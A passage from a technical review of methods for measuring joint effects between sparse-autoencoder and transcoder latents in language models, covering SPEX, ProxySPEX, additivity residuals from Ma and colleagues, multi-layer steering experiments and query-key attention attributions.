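Part of SPEX's advantage comes simply from including interactions. For reviews of 32 to 63 words, a regression on all pairs reached 0.90, not far below SPEX. On longer reviews, Kang and colleagues could no longer compute the regression but could still run SPEX. SPEX's margin over the best single-word method was smaller on a harder task, in which Llama-3.2-3B answered questions about paragraphs of 256 to 511 words. SPEX reached 0.48 and the single-word method reached 0.44.

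The falling number of coefficients in the table suggests that SPEX may work poorly for latents. Each way of sorting has only 256 bins, which individual effects share with interactions. If most of the 235 active latents at a token have some effect of their own, those effects nearly fill the bins before any pair is counted. With 4,700 latents, the individual effects alone would overload the bins. Having more bins than latents would require 8,192 bins and about 1.6 million runs, so 50,688 runs are enough only if the great majority of the latents have almost no effect. Subtracting a fitted additive model from v before decoding could help, but errors in that model would still add noise to every bin. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when the coefficients are not sparse.

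### ProxySPEX: reading interactions from trees

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) replace the planned runs with random ones and the decoding with a fitted model, the proxy. They first run the language model on αn log₂ n coalitions drawn uniformly at random, where n is the number of players and α is between 2 and 8. They base this scaling loosely on results about recovering sparse signals.

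They then fit gradient-boosted decision trees to the results. A decision tree sorts coalitions by whether they contain particular players and predicts one value for each final group. Boosting adds up the predictions of many such trees, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

The Fourier coefficients follow exactly from the trees. Consider a tree for an output of 1 that requires both A and B. It splits on A first and, among coalitions with A, on B. At the lower split, the prediction is 0 without B and 1 with B, which is ½ + ½u_B. At the upper split, the prediction is 0 without A and ½ + ½u_B with A. Averaging the two branches gives the terms without A, and half their difference gives the terms with A:

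v = ¼ + ¼u_A + ¼u_B + ¼u_A u_B

The pair's Banzhaf score is four times the last coefficient, which gives the correct value of 1. In practice, Butler and colleagues keep only the largest coefficients, about 200 in two of their tasks, and sometimes refit them to the sampled runs.

On the film reviews and an image-captioning task, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX to reach the same faithfulness. It was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for the larger captioning model, because fitting the trees also takes time. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted v about 15 to 25 per cent better than a LASSO model that included only single effects.

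Butler and colleagues also applied the method to a much larger game, in which the players were 50,000 training images. Here v measured how confidently an image classifier trained on a random half of the images labelled a test image. They reused 300,000 existing classifiers, which corresponds to an α of only 0.38. The negative interactions they display are mostly between near-duplicate images, which is plausible. But they did not check the scores by retraining classifiers without particular pairs, so this is better evidence that the method runs at this scale than that its scores are accurate.

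ProxySPEX scores measure interactions in the proxy, which may differ from those in the model. Its successor, ProxySHAP, by Thies and colleagues, estimates the interactions in the difference between v and the proxy and adds them to the proxy's. It also calculates the indices directly from the trees, avoiding a step whose computation can grow exponentially with tree depth. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX.

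The correction adds sampling noise, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for games with fewer than 30 players. For larger games with n players, the number of runs should be far above n for pairs and n² for triples. With 235 latents, this is practical for pairs, but triples would need far more than about 55,000 runs. Without the correction, two latents get a score of exactly zero unless some tree splits on both of them along one path, so a zero may only mean that the trees missed the pair.

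### When large interactions have no smaller parts

Boosted trees work well when large interactions are hierarchical, meaning that the smaller sets of features within them also have large Fourier coefficients. The training algorithm normally chooses each split for its immediate benefit. It splits on A if A alone improves the prediction, and a later split on B can then capture how A's effect depends on B.

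| Game | Constant | A | B | AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: 1 if both are present | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| OR: 1 if either is present | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Parity: 1 if exactly one is present | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Reversal: A adds 1 without B and −1 with B | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each coefficient is an average over the four coalitions. For AND, v is nonzero only when both latents are present, where every product of codes is +1, so each average is ¼. For OR, the pair's average is (−1 − 1 + 1)/4 = −¼, since the product is −1 when only one latent is present. In both games the single-latent coefficients are as large in magnitude as the pair's, so both games fit the hierarchy. AND fits even though its only nonzero dividend belongs to the pair, because a single latent's Fourier coefficient averages over coalitions with and without the other latent.

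Parity has no coefficients for single features. Splitting on A leaves an average output of 0.5 on both sides, so the split gives a tree no immediate benefit. The reversal game, which resembles negation, is easier. Splitting on A first doesn't help there either, but a tree can split on B first and then on A.

A latent's own coefficient is half its average effect in random coalitions. If the latent sometimes has an effect and that effect never changes sign, the coefficient can't be zero. ProxySPEX should therefore suit latents that reinforce or duplicate each other. It is more likely to miss latents that push the output up in some coalitions and down in others, so that these effects nearly cancel.

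Butler and colleagues measured how common the hierarchical pattern is for words and image patches. For each set with one of the largest coefficients, they calculated what share of its subsets with one fewer member also had one of the largest coefficients. The average share was above 80 per cent in 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. AND would score 100 per cent, and parity 50 per cent, because the constant counts as a success. They also built artificial games from ten random sets of five players, with no effects from smaller sets, and confirmed that boosted trees perform poorly on them. It is unknown whether interactions between latents are hierarchical.

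Even a hierarchical interaction can be hard to find if it involves many latents. If an output is 1 only when five latents are all present, and 0 otherwise, it has 32 Fourier coefficients of about 0.03 each, and only one random coalition in 32 contains all five latents. Dictionaries that split one latent into several make such cases more likely. SPEX also has trouble with them, because a single five-way interaction can take up 32 bins.

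### The closest test: attention heads

AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) lists removing a model's internal components as one use of SPEX and ProxySPEX. The published example is Butler and colleagues' study of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took three layers at a time, treated the 96 heads as players, and set the outputs of absent heads to zero. The value v was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. For each group of layers they ran 5,000 random coalitions, which took about two and a half hours on one H100 GPU.

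They used the fitted models to choose which heads to keep, and tested the results on the remaining 111 questions. In early, middle and late layers, heads chosen with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than heads chosen with LASSO or the best of 5,000 random selections. Accounting for interactions therefore helped in choosing heads. Interactions, especially those within a layer, also made up a larger share of the variance in deeper layers.

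The size of the within-layer share is hard to interpret because when Butler and colleagues removed heads, they scaled up the remaining heads in the same layer to compensate. Removing one head therefore changed the contribution of all the others in its layer, which can create within-layer interactions even if the heads are otherwise additive. The scaling rule was the same in all layers, so it may not explain the increase with depth.

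The same 96 heads are present on every prompt, so these algorithms can use one game to cover 120 questions. But the active latents change with the prompt, which usually requires a new game each time.

### What a run on latents would cost

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a run of SPEX or ProxySPEX on SAE or transcoder latents. The head study allows a rough estimate of the running time. Evaluating one coalition on 120 questions took 1.7 seconds with an 8-billion-parameter model, or about 14 milliseconds per prompt. The table applies that speed to a game on one prompt.

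| Method | Runs for 235 latents | Time | Runs for 4,700 latents | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair on one background | 27,731 | 7 minutes | 11 million | 43 hours |
| SPEX with 256 bins | 35,328 | 8 minutes | 50,688 | 12 minutes |
| ProxySPEX, α = 2 | 3,702 | 1 minute | 115,000 | 27 minutes |
| ProxySPEX, α = 8 | 14,808 | 3.5 minutes | 459,000 | 1.8 hours |

These times exclude fitting the trees and decoding. They could be shorter for an edit at a single layer, since only the later layers need to run again. They could be longer if the researcher recomputes later latents with a large CLT. SPEX looks faster than ProxySPEX at 4,700 latents only because SPEX's number of bins stays fixed.

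Computing interactions for a single token is clearly feasible. Covering one token in each of 1,000 prompts, with α = 8, would take about 58 hours on one GPU. Covering all 20 tokens of each prompt would take about 1,800 hours.

The accuracy of these methods is more uncertain than the compute they need. Both algorithms draw coalitions in which each player is present half of the time. With 235 latents, nearly every coalition keeps between 95 and 140 of them, so the runs test a heavily damaged activation and almost never one close to the original. This sampling matches the definition of the Banzhaf index. Both papers also give formulas for converting the coefficients to Shapley-type indices, but those indices depend on very small and very large coalitions, which the algorithms rarely or never sample. The accuracy of the converted scores therefore depends on how well the fitted model extrapolates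 to those coalitions.

To answer questions about the intact model, a researcher could fit the trees to coalitions that keep each latent with probability 0.9, then use the fitted trees to calculate second differences on backgrounds that keep about 90% of the latents. SPEX does not allow this because its decoding depends on the planned coalitions.

In either case, it makes sense to use the algorithms to pick candidate pairs and then measure those pairs directly. Checking 50 pairs on 100 new backgrounds each takes 20,000 runs, or about five minutes at the same speed. The new runs would help identify pairs that ranked highly by chance or because of errors in the proxy. They can't recover pairs that the search missed, so it is worth also measuring some randomly chosen pairs to estimate how many it missed.

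## What has been measured among SAE latents

The published results for latents come from smaller games than SPEX and ProxySPEX can handle. The most detailed are in an October 2026 preprint by Ma and colleagues, who measured how well individual effects predict the effect of removing or adding several latents together. Individual effects explained over 90 per cent of the variation in the output when they removed latents from one of the main layers they studied, but only about 36 per cent when they steered a model with latents from 16 layers at once.

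### How the additivity residual works

The additivity residual, SAR, is the share of the variance over random coalitions that the best model of a given order leaves unexplained. If aᵣ is the best model with a constant and one coefficient for each set of up to r latents, then

SARᵣ = (average of [v(S) − aᵣ(S)]²) / (variance of v(S))

SAR₁ allows only individual effects, and SAR₂ adds pairs.

Ma and colleagues' first theorem shows what the residual consists of. If each latent is present independently with probability p, then

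SARᵣ = Σ [p(1 − p)]^|B| · (average of Δ_B v)² / (variance of v), where the sum runs over all sets B of more than r latents.

Here Δ_B v extends the second difference to sets of any size, and the average runs over backgrounds. At p = ½, the part that pairs explain is

SAR₁ − SAR₂ = (1/16) · Σ (Banzhaf score of i and j)² / (variance of v), with the sum over all pairs.

Dividing this by SAR₁ gives ρ₂, the share of the non-additive variation that pairs explain. In the four-latent example used earlier to compare the indices, pairs reduce the residual from 0.30 to 0.06, and ρ₂ is 0.79.

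The second theorem concerns ranking, since someone choosing which latents to keep may only need to know which of two coalitions gives the higher output. If a model puts coalitions S and T in the wrong order, its predicted gap is zero or has the opposite sign to the true gap between v(S) and v(T), so its errors on S and T differ by at least the size of the true gap. The squared gaps of wrongly ordered pairs therefore can't add up to more than the squared differences in error. Ma and colleagues define the ordering error as the average squared gap, counting correctly ordered pairs as zero, divided by twice the variance of v. Confusing two coalitions with nearly equal outputs thus adds little to the ordering error. For the best model of order r, this error is at most SARᵣ.

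A small SAR thus guarantees a good ranking, but the ranking can also be good when the SAR is large. In the four-latent example, the best additive model leaves 30 per cent of the variance unexplained but never reverses the order of two coalitions with different outputs.

### Removing latents at one layer

The main experiments used Gemma-3 4B at layer 22, Mistral-7B at layer 24 and Llama-3.1 8B at layer 21. Ma and colleagues used 384 coalitions of the 16 most active latents on each prompt, 256 to fit the models and 128 to calculate the residuals.

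The study covered six behaviours, all measured with logits: copying a repeated name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a pronoun after a short biography, recalling facts from a dataset called CounterFact, identifying the indirect object, and comparing two numbers. The table gives the median SAR₁ over 1,000 prompts.

| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
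| Copying a name | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Choosing a pronoun | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.082 |
| Recalling a fact | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Indirect object | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| Comparing numbers | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.056 |

Numerical error doesn't explain these values. When Ma and colleagues replaced the readout with a linear function of the activation, for which the true residual is zero, the largest median was below 10⁻¹². Pairs usually account for most of the residual. In Mistral, they explain between 76 and 87 per cent of it on five of the six behaviours, though in Gemma they explain only 28 per cent on the number-comparison task.

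The result depends heavily on the layer. At layer 8 of Mistral, SAR₁ was 0.18 for copying, 0.27 for facts and 0.13 for indirect objects, several times the values at layer 24. Three models were tested on these three behaviours, and SAR₁ was lower at the latest sampled layer than at the earliest in eight of the nine comparisons. One likely reason is that an edit at a late layer passes through fewer nonlinear steps.

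Llama doesn't follow this pattern neatly. Its residual at layer 27 was 0.26 for copying and 0.18 for indirect objects, compared with 0.045 and 0.042 at layer 21. The Llama column would therefore look much less additive if the main experiments had used layer 27.

### Are SAE latents better than arbitrary directions?

Low residuals could come from the model rather than the SAE. If the later layers respond almost linearly to any change at the site, any way of dividing up the activation would look additive. To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions fᵢdᵢ with 16 random mixtures that span the same subspace and have the same sum. The empty and full coalitions stay the same, but the intermediate ones change.

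The SAE latents had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. The gap was largest for pronoun choice in Mistral, at 0.024 compared with 0.141. For number comparison in the same model, the medians were almost equal, at 0.065 and 0.066, and the latents had the lower residual on only 54 per cent of prompts. The mixtures also became more additive with depth in eight of nine comparisons, so at least part of that trend comes from the model and not the SAE.

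However, the mixtures also produce more unusual activations than the latents do. Each latent's contribution is either absent or at full strength in an ordinary coalition, but a coalition of mixtures scales it by some other multiple. These multiples have the same average and spread as in ordinary coalitions, but with 16 latents roughly a third of them are below zero or above one. An SAE latent can't have a negative activation, so the model may be responding partly to activations that don't normally occur. The comparison supports the claim that SAE latents are more additive than arbitrary directions, but it probably overstates the difference. A control that keeps every contribution within its normal range would be more convincing.

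Good reconstruction doesn't seem to make an SAE more additive in this sense. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at one site in Gemma-3 1B and calculated how often an additive model predicted the wrong direction for a change in behaviour. Across prompts, this error rate correlated with SAR₁ at 0.27 to 0.43, depending on the behaviour. Its correlation with the unexplained variance of the activation was slightly negative.

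### What pair terms add

Ma and colleagues scored each fitted model by its rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs on the test coalitions. Adding pair terms raised the average rank fidelity across the 18 combinations from 0.978 to 0.996. To check whether the gain came only from having more coefficients, they replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen triple terms. The models with pair terms gave better rankings in all 18 combinations.

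An additive model already ranks coalitions very well, so the pair model's improvement is easier to see in other measures. Sign error is the share of coalitions for which a model wrongly predicts whether v is higher or lower than with all 16 latents present. Averaged over the 18 combinations, it was 9.0 per cent for the additive model and 5.1 per cent for the pair model. When the models were used to pick the best test coalition, the additive model's choice fell short of the true best by 2.7 per cent of the range of v on average, and the pair model's choice by 0.5 per cent.

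The pair model has 137 coefficients, so it needs many coalitions. Ma and colleagues refitted it with fewer and found that its advantage depended on how many were used. The right-hand columns of the table show results corrected for this with a standard approximation. When a regression with k coefficients is fitted to n samples, its error on new samples is about 1 + k/(n − k − 1) times that of the best possible fit.

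| Coalitions used for fitting | Combinations where pairs improved the ranking | Measured SAR₂ | Expected inflation | Corrected SAR₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 9 of 18 | 0.031 | 7.2 | 0.004 |
| 192 | 17 of 18 | 0.015 | 3.5 | 0.004 |
| 224 | 18 of 18 | 0.011 | 2.6 | 0.004 |
| 256 | 18 of 18 | 0.009 | 2.2 | 0.004 |

The corrected values agree closely, which suggests that nearly all the change with budget is estimation error. If so, larger groups account for only about 0.4 per cent of the variance in a typical setting, less than half of what the measured residual implies. Ma and colleagues warn against treating the measured SAR₂ as a precise estimate. Their rankings are more reliable. Across five new sets of coalitions for the same prompts, SAR₁ typically varied by about 14 per cent, but rank fidelity varied by less than half a per cent.

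Including more latents made the game less additive. At layer 17 of Gemma-3 1B, going from 6 to 20 latents raised SAR₁ from 0.046 to 0.087 for comparing numbers, from 0.055 to 0.069 for indirect objects, and from 0.021 to 0.032 for copying. In a large dictionary, 20 is a small fraction of the latents active on a token, so the residual for all of them could be higher.

### Steering with many latents

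Ma and colleagues also measured joint effects in steering, using a method from *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025). For each layer, the method selects the latent whose activation correlates best with correct answers. It then adds that latent's decoder direction, scaled by the latent's average activation on correctly answered questions.

Ma and colleagues took 16 of these latents for Llama-3.1 8B, each from a different layer between 12 and 30. They tested 1,024 combinations on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question. The value v was accuracy, either overall or on the 100 questions from one subject. They fitted the models to half of the combinations and tested them on the other half.

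| Subject | Residual, single effects | Residual, with pairs | Rank fidelity, single effects | Rank fidelity, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.642 | 0.389 | 0.587 | 0.779 |
| Chemistry | 0.918 | 0.565 | 0.317 | 0.713 |
| Engineering | 0.224 | 0.187 | 0.873 | 0.869 |
| Physics | 0.907 | 0.942 | 0.313 | 0.367 |
| Economics | 0.578 | 0.615 | 0.656 | 0.647 |
| Mathematics | 0.615 | 0.654 | 0.624 | 0.599 |
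| Law | 0.769 | 0.928 | 0.506 | 0.416 |

Pair terms helped a lot overall, but they increased the residual in five of the 14 subjects and also worsened the ranking in economics, mathematics and law. With perfect estimates, adding terms could never increase the residual. It rose because 512 combinations were too few to estimate 120 extra coefficients usefully, so the pairs in those subjects may still have joint effects. With the same correction as before, adding pairs would reduce law's residual from about 0.74 to 0.68 and the overall residual from about 0.62 to 0.28. Much of the variation in steering therefore seems to involve three or more latents, whereas almost none did in the removal experiments.

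Several differences between the experiments could explain this:

- **Layers.** The removal experiments edit one layer. In the steering experiment, a direction added at layer 12 changes the input to every later layer, including those where other directions are added. Such chains create interactions, as they do when a researcher recomputes later transcoder latents.
- **Readout.** A question counts as correct only if the right option has the highest logit, so accuracy is a step function of the logits. Two latents can have additive effects on every logit and still interact in accuracy, because it may take both to change an answer. With 100 questions per subject, a single changed answer moves v by a full percentage point.
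- **Weak individual effects.** SAR is a ratio, so it can be high because single latents do little. When Cho and colleagues tested their latents individually on MMLU-Pro with this model, only 5 of 31 improved accuracy. At most five of the 16 steering latents are therefore likely to have passed that test.
- **Strength.** Steering can push activations outside their normal range. Cho and colleagues multiplied all their steering coefficients for Gemma-2 2B by a common factor and measured how often the model refused harmful requests. The rate rose from 46 per cent without steering to 60 per cent at normal strength, then fell to 7.5 per cent at double strength, when the model stopped working properly.

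Ma and colleagues didn't vary these factors separately, so the contribution of each is unknown. SAR₁ also depends on the number of steering latents. It was 0.26 with six and 0.79 with 20.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* used a simpler setup and found steering to be almost perfectly additive. It steered two latents for different concepts, such as sentiment and subject area, at the same layer of Pythia-70M or Gemma-2-2B. Linear classifiers at the final layer measured how far each concept's log-odds changed. The sum of the two separate changes predicted the joint change with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00, even though the strongest settings raised a latent to five times its maximum activation. High strength alone therefore doesn't make steering non-additive. The contrast with MMLU-Pro suggests that the number of layers and the use of accuracy as the metric matter more. However, the high R² may also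 reflect the wide range of strengths tested, because if one latent dominates the strongest interventions, the sum will fit well regardless of how the two latents interact.

In the same study, steering one concept usually changed others too. These unwanted side effects were additive, so better models of interactions wouldn't remove them.

### Other studies of joint removal

Studies that remove latents together often use "synergy" and "redundancy" in ways that don't match the sign of the second difference. Suppose an output of 1 requires both latents A and B. Removing either one lowers the output by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1, which is less than the sum of the individual drops, 2. If either latent is enough to produce the output, removing one has no effect and removing both lowers the output by 1, which is more than the sum, 0. A joint drop below the sum therefore suggests that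 the output requires both latents, and a joint drop above it suggests that either latent can replace the other.

*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured how much removing the top two French latents raised a model's prediction loss. On French text, removing both raised the loss by more than the sum of their separate increases in some layers. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint increase was close to the sum. The paper calls the larger joint increase on French text synergy, but the pattern fits two latents that can partly replace each other.

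It could also come from the loss function. Suppose the correct word leads its only rival by 4 logits, and each latent contributes 2 of them. Removing one latent raises the loss by 0.11 and removing both raises it by 0.68, about three times the sum, even though the effects on the logits are exactly additive. Small changes in the logits would look nearly additive in the loss, which may explain why the Spanish and Japanese results did.

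*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov removed SAE latents and measured the effect on latents in a later layer. Removing two latents together had 0.74 times the summed effect of removing each alone. For eight groups of three, mostly latents from the same biological pathway, the ratio was 0.59. Only seven of 5,000 effects on later latents were larger than the sum.

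Kendiukhov concludes that the latents are redundant and that the model has no logic gates that need several of them at once. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because such gates would also give ratios below one (0.5 for a gate that needs two latents, 0.33 for one that needs three). A simpler explanation for the low ratios is that a later latent can't fall below zero, so once removing A has switched it off, removing B has no further effect on it. Kendiukhov also measured effects in standard deviations, and effects in those units don't have to add up even when the raw effects do.

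Other studies remove or steer whole groups of latents but lack the comparison needed to judge additivity. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), removing one of ten name-selective latents in GPT-2 reduced the logit difference on prompts with that latent's name by an average of 0.67. Removing the top 15 still left the model correct on 98 per cent of prompts, which the paper attributes to redundant pathways. But each latent responds mainly to its own name and has almost no effect on other prompts, so removing 15 may change the logit difference on each prompt about as much as removing one. The result would be compatible with exact additivity in that case.

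Removing a group of latents can also have a large effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), removing nine of the latents that a model uses to infer a task from examples in its prompt reduced accuracy on one task from 100 to 18.4 per cent. Removing nine latents with similar activation levels left accuracy at 93.6 per cent on average. This comparison doesn't show how much of the drop each latent would cause if removed alone.

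The steering results have a similar gap. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) suppressed three latents at once, and the model produced sentence skeletons filled with placeholder words. When only one was suppressed, the model seemed to draw on the content of the other two. Under the paper's stricter comparison, amplifying the latents jointly had 1.6 times the effect of amplifying a single one, but this could easily happen if the three effects simply add.

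Deng, Hu and colleagues, in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, amplified groups of latents for a concept, such as a country, together with groups for a relation, such as "capital city". The model then produced answers that matched both. This is good evidence that the groups can be usefully combined, but the result doesn't require an interaction between them. If one group raises the logits of words related to France and the other raises the logits of capital cities, both raise the logit of "Paris".

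### Nearly additive, or not additive enough?

In Ma and colleagues' removal results, adding up the effects of individual latents predicts well how logits respond to removing latents at one late layer. Even among the tenth of prompts with the highest SAR₁, the additive model's average rank fidelity was between 0.93 and 0.95. A researcher who only wants a rough ranking may not need pair terms.

But joint effects can be large even when they account for a small share of the variance. Suppose 16 latents each have an average effect of 1. Their individual effects contribute 4 to the variance, while a pair with a Banzhaf score of 1 contributes only 1/16. A SAR₁ of 0.04 would then be consistent with two or three pairs whose joint effects are as large as the effect of a single latent. A low residual therefore doesn't rule out a joint effect that a circuit explanation depends on.

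Many small interactions can also add up near the intact model. In the same example, the residual could come from all 120 pairs, each with a score of only 0.15. If the scores are all positive, v rises by 12.5 from an average coalition to the full one, but the additive model predicts a rise of 8. Random coalitions give little evidence of this gap because they rarely contain nearly all the latents. The sign errors, which are based on comparing each coalition with the full one, suggest that such an effect may matter in practice. Ma and colleagues also found that pair terms still improved rankings when each latent was present with probability 0.75, but even then a typical coalition lacks four of the 16 latents.

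Their choice of latents could have raised or lowered the residual. Choosing by activation can miss latents with large effects, as in Guo and colleagues' "Turkish" example, while removing several of the most active latents at once may cause unusually large disturbances. Testing latents at a single layer also excludes chains between layers, which probably produce many of the interactions in a circuit.

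Near-additivity seems well supported for logits and small groups of active latents at some middle and late layers, but extending it to early layers, steering across many layers, or circuits would be a mistake. As of October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated even the narrower claim. Repeating the removal experiment with latents from several layers, while still measuring logits, would show whether the large residuals in steering come from intervening on many layers or from measuring accuracy.

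Ma and colleagues report totals over all pairs without identifying which pairs interact. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) gives a rare example with named latents, from a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B. A layer-0 latent that detects words starting with J has an interaction score of about +0.156 with a layer-5 latent for given names, and about −0.375 with another layer-0 latent for "Jacob". Both signs make sense, because an initial J can strengthen the evidence that a word is a name but adds little once the "Jacob" latent is active. The example comes from a case study of a single latent, chosen because ordinary pruning would have discarded it, so it doesn't show how common such pairs are.

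## Joint effects read from weights or built into the dictionary

Some parts of a transformer have formulas simple enough to calculate joint effects without running any coalitions. An attention score, for example, is a sum of products of two latents' activations, and each product is exactly that pair's second difference. Some researchers instead put product terms into the dictionary, so that its decoder can add an extra term when two latents are active together.

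Work of this kind uses "interaction" in two senses. The first is a term that helps reconstruct an activation, such as an extra direction that appears when latents for "star" and "coffee" are both active. The second is a joint effect on the model's later computation, which coalition scores measure. A pair of latents can have either without the other. The extra direction has no effect on behaviour if later layers don't respond to it, and two latents whose contributions add exactly in the activation can still interact in the next MLP.

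### Attention scores before the softmax

An attention head copies information to one token's position (the query position) from that token and earlier ones (the key positions). How much it copies from each depends on a score, xᵀWy, where x is the activation at the query position, y the activation at the key position, and W a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. Replacing both activations with their SAE decompositions gives

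score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ(x) fⱼ(y) · dᵢᵀ W dⱼ + terms that involve the decoder bias or the reconstruction errors

If a researcher removes latent i at the query position and latent j at the key position, separately and together, the second difference of the score is fᵢ(x) fⱼ(y) · dᵢᵀWdⱼ. Each term of the score contains at most one latent from each position, so this difference is the same on every background and all four interaction indices agree. Two latents at the same position have a second difference of zero, unless the token attends to itself. The product of a latent with the bias or with a fixed error is part of that latent's individual effect.

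*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) calls these products QK attributions, after "query" and "key". The paper computes them for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using SAEs trained on the residual stream at every layer, and lists them by size. The products are exact only if the normalization before the head is held fixed. In models with rotary position embeddings, W also depends on the positions of the two tokens.

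The number of products grows quadratically with the number of active latents. K active latents at each position, plus the bias and the error, give (K + 2)² terms for each head and pair of positions. With 235 active latents, that is 56,169 terms. A 20-token prompt has 210 pairs of positions, so each head has about 11.8 million terms. Computing them takes matrix multiplications but no extra model runs, so the harder problem is choosing which terms to read.

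Kamath and colleagues compute head loadings, which measure how much each head contributes to the connection between two latents in adjacent layers, and read the products only for heads with high loadings. They need an SAE at every layer because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two latents. The drawback is that SAEs, unlike transcoders, leave the connections through MLPs nonlinear.

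### What the products revealed

In a prompt about visiting Aunt Sally, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally". Earlier attribution graphs showed that the answer came from the first "Sally", but not why the model attended to that token. The products suggest that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" latents from the key side of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names.

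They had to edit roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads to get this result. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many edits. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. If so, the heads partly replace each other, a joint effect not visible in any single head's products.

When "Aunt Mary Sue" replaced "Aunt Sally", two kinds of latent pairs contributed separately. "Mary" latents on the query side matched "token after 'Mary'" latents on the key side, and latents for names of aunts and uncles matched each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", were weak. A list of important latents would not show which ones pair with each other.

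The signs of the products can also differ between heads. When Claude 3.5 Haiku checks whether a banana is yellow, products of "banana" and "yellow" latents raise the scores of one group of heads and lower the scores of another. Kamath and colleagues call these concordance heads and discordance heads, respectively. With "red" in place of "yellow", the signs reverse. Adding up a pair's products over all heads could therefore hide the pair's effect, because positive and negative products cancel.

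To test this account, the researchers suppressed a "yellow" latent and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This is good evidence that the colour latents affect the answer through these heads. Computing a second difference for colour and fruit would also require runs with the "banana" latents removed.

A later page of the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, applies the same method to a head active on rhyming poetry. The largest products in this head involve latents for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, as in "dream" and "gleam". In a head that copies text exactly, they would instead link a token to whatever followed its previous occurrence.

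### How the softmax couples positions

The products add up only in the score. The head then applies a softmax, which divides the exponential of each key position's score by the sum of these exponentials over all key positions. A product's effect therefore depends on the scores of other positions.

Suppose a pair's product is 2, and the key position's score is 0 unless both latents are present. The table shows the share of attention this position gets when there is only one other position to attend to.

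| Score of the other position | Attention with one latent or neither | Attention with both | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

The same product can have a large effect on attention or almost none. If it adds 2 to the score of every key position, it has no effect, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

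The softmax also creates joint effects between latents that have no product term. For example, suppose three key positions each have a score of 0, latent B adds 2 to the first score, and latent C adds 2 to the second. The first position's share of attention is 0.333 with neither latent, 0.787 with B alone, 0.107 with C alone and 0.468 with both, so the second difference is −0.09. QK attributions would list B and C as two individual effects.

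Attention then multiplies the information that the head copies. If a query-side latent raises attention to a position, it increases the effect of everything the head copies from there, including latents that did not contribute to the attention score. The query-side latent therefore interacts with those latents even though its product with them is zero.

Kamath and colleagues note that explaining why a head attended to one position may require explaining why it did not attend to others, and that they still have to look for such inhibition by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) recounts an older dispute about how much attention reveals. A 2019 study found that attention weights correlated poorly with the importance of inputs, and later researchers replied that the weights can be meaningful under certain conditions.

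QK attributions therefore measure joint effects on later computation, but only up to the attention score. They would make a good screen for pairs at different positions. A researcher could multiply each product by the gradient of the readout with respect to that score and run coalitions only for the largest results. One backward pass provides these gradients for every head. The screen would still miss pairs like B and C, and any head whose gradient is near zero because another head can replace it.

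Other methods decompose attention differently. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* trains transcoders for queries and keys, then uses masking to keep only a sparse set of pairs. Its rationale is that most products are noise that hardly changes attention after the softmax. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the query and key weight matrices into simple components and measures how strongly pairs of components interact, both in general and on a particular input. These scores describe parts of the weights, so they don't apply directly to latents.

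*Feature-Resolved Attention* (Manning-Coe, Aljaafari and colleagues) splits attention into contributions from individual latents and uses them to steer the model. The paper reports completely suppressing a bad behaviour that a small model had been trained to show. This suggests that latents' contributions to attention can affect behaviour, but suppression alone doesn't show that any two latents interact.

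### Scoring every pair from the weights

QK attributions use the activations on a particular prompt. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) calculates a query-key score without activations for every pair of latents in an SAE, for each head in the next layer. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents, this gives about 268 million scores per head. Coalition methods can't score pairs that are never active together in any sample of text, but this method can.

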